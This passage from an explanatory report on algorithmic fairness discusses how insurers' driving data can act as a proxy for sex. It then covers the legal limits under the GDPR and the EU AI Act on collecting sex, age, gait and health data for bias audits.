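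| Drivers | Braking is related to risk in both sexes | Braking only reveals sex |
|---|---|---|
| Men who brake hard | 9.6 | 10 |
| Other men | 6.4 | 10 |
| Women who brake hard | 9.6 | 6 |
| Other women | 6.4 | 6 |
| Everyone who brakes hard | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Everyone else | 6.4 | 6.4 |

An insurer that does not know its customers' sex has only the last two rows, which are identical under both explanations, so it would charge the same prices either way. Those prices are accurate if braking is related to risk in both sexes. But if braking only reveals sex, women who brake hard pay for 9.6 claims although they make 6, because they drive like most men.

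With data on sex, the insurer could tell the explanations apart by checking whether braking predicts claims separately among men and among women. Ayuso and colleagues' result fits the first explanation better, because under the second, sex would still improve the predictions after braking was included. But a statistically insignificant result does not prove that sex has no effect. Adding sex to the model also becomes a less informative test as the driving data reveal sex more accurately. If the data identified everyone's sex, adding it could not improve the model under either explanation. Boucher and Pigeon's long list of driving variables may reveal much more about sex than distance alone does, so the smaller benefit of adding sex to their model is weaker evidence that the model captures the causes of accidents.

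### Who may collect the attribute for an audit?

An insurer needs to know its customers' sex to find out which explanation is right, but collecting this information is risky. Customers may suspect that the company will use it in decisions, and an audit that finds a disparity may become evidence in a lawsuit. Sharma reports that lenders rarely know their customers' demographic group and usually estimate it, for example from surnames and addresses.

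European privacy law restricts the use of sex and age less than developers may assume. Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, explains that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to a fixed list of categories, which includes ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health, and genetic and biometric data, but not sex or age. A company still needs a lawful reason to collect a person's sex or age, but it does not need one of the strict exceptions that apply to the special categories. It must also collect no more than it needs and tell people how it will use the information. Many employers already have both facts in their personnel files, though they would have to check that they may lawfully use them for an audit.

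Gait data are harder to classify, because the GDPR gives biometric data special protection only when a company processes them to identify a particular person. A system that recognises employees by their walk would clearly qualify, but one that only estimates the weight of a box would not on that ground. Its recordings could still count as health data if they revealed an illness such as Parkinson's disease.

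How far this extends is disputed. According to Papageorgiou, the Court of Justice considers it enough that data are capable of revealing sensitive information indirectly. Some legal scholars fear that this would cover almost all data, and propose applying the special rules only if the company intends to infer something sensitive or if the inference is reliable. An employer who records gait only to estimate loads might avoid the rules under the intention test, but not under the Court's broader approach if the recordings could reveal an illness. An inference about someone's health counts as sensitive even if it is wrong, so a company cannot avoid the rules by arguing that its classifier makes mistakes.

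The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems process specially protected data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many of those used to hire and manage workers. The exception applies only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. Providers must also restrict access to the protected data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The Act applies to foreign companies that sell such systems in the EU.

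An audit that uses only sex and age does not need this exception, unless the gait recordings themselves count as specially protected. Developers need it if they also want to test for differences by ethnicity or disability. They need it even if they guess these attributes from other data, because the guesses are specially protected too. Papageorgiou decides whether guessing the attributes or asking people for them is lawful by comparing how intrusive, effective and reasonable each method is.

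An amendment to the AI Act took effect in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. The European Commission had also proposed extending the exception for bias detection to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, so developers of systems outside the high-risk category need to check the final wording before relying on it.

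Once these duties apply, providers will have to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination. But as Ceccon and colleagues point out, the Act does not specify how. It sets no limit on how accurately a model's inputs may reveal sex, and does not specify which error gaps are acceptable or how many people a test must include. A provider could therefore report training data with equal numbers of men and women, as Lim and D'Souza's had, and still miss the difference in errors they found.
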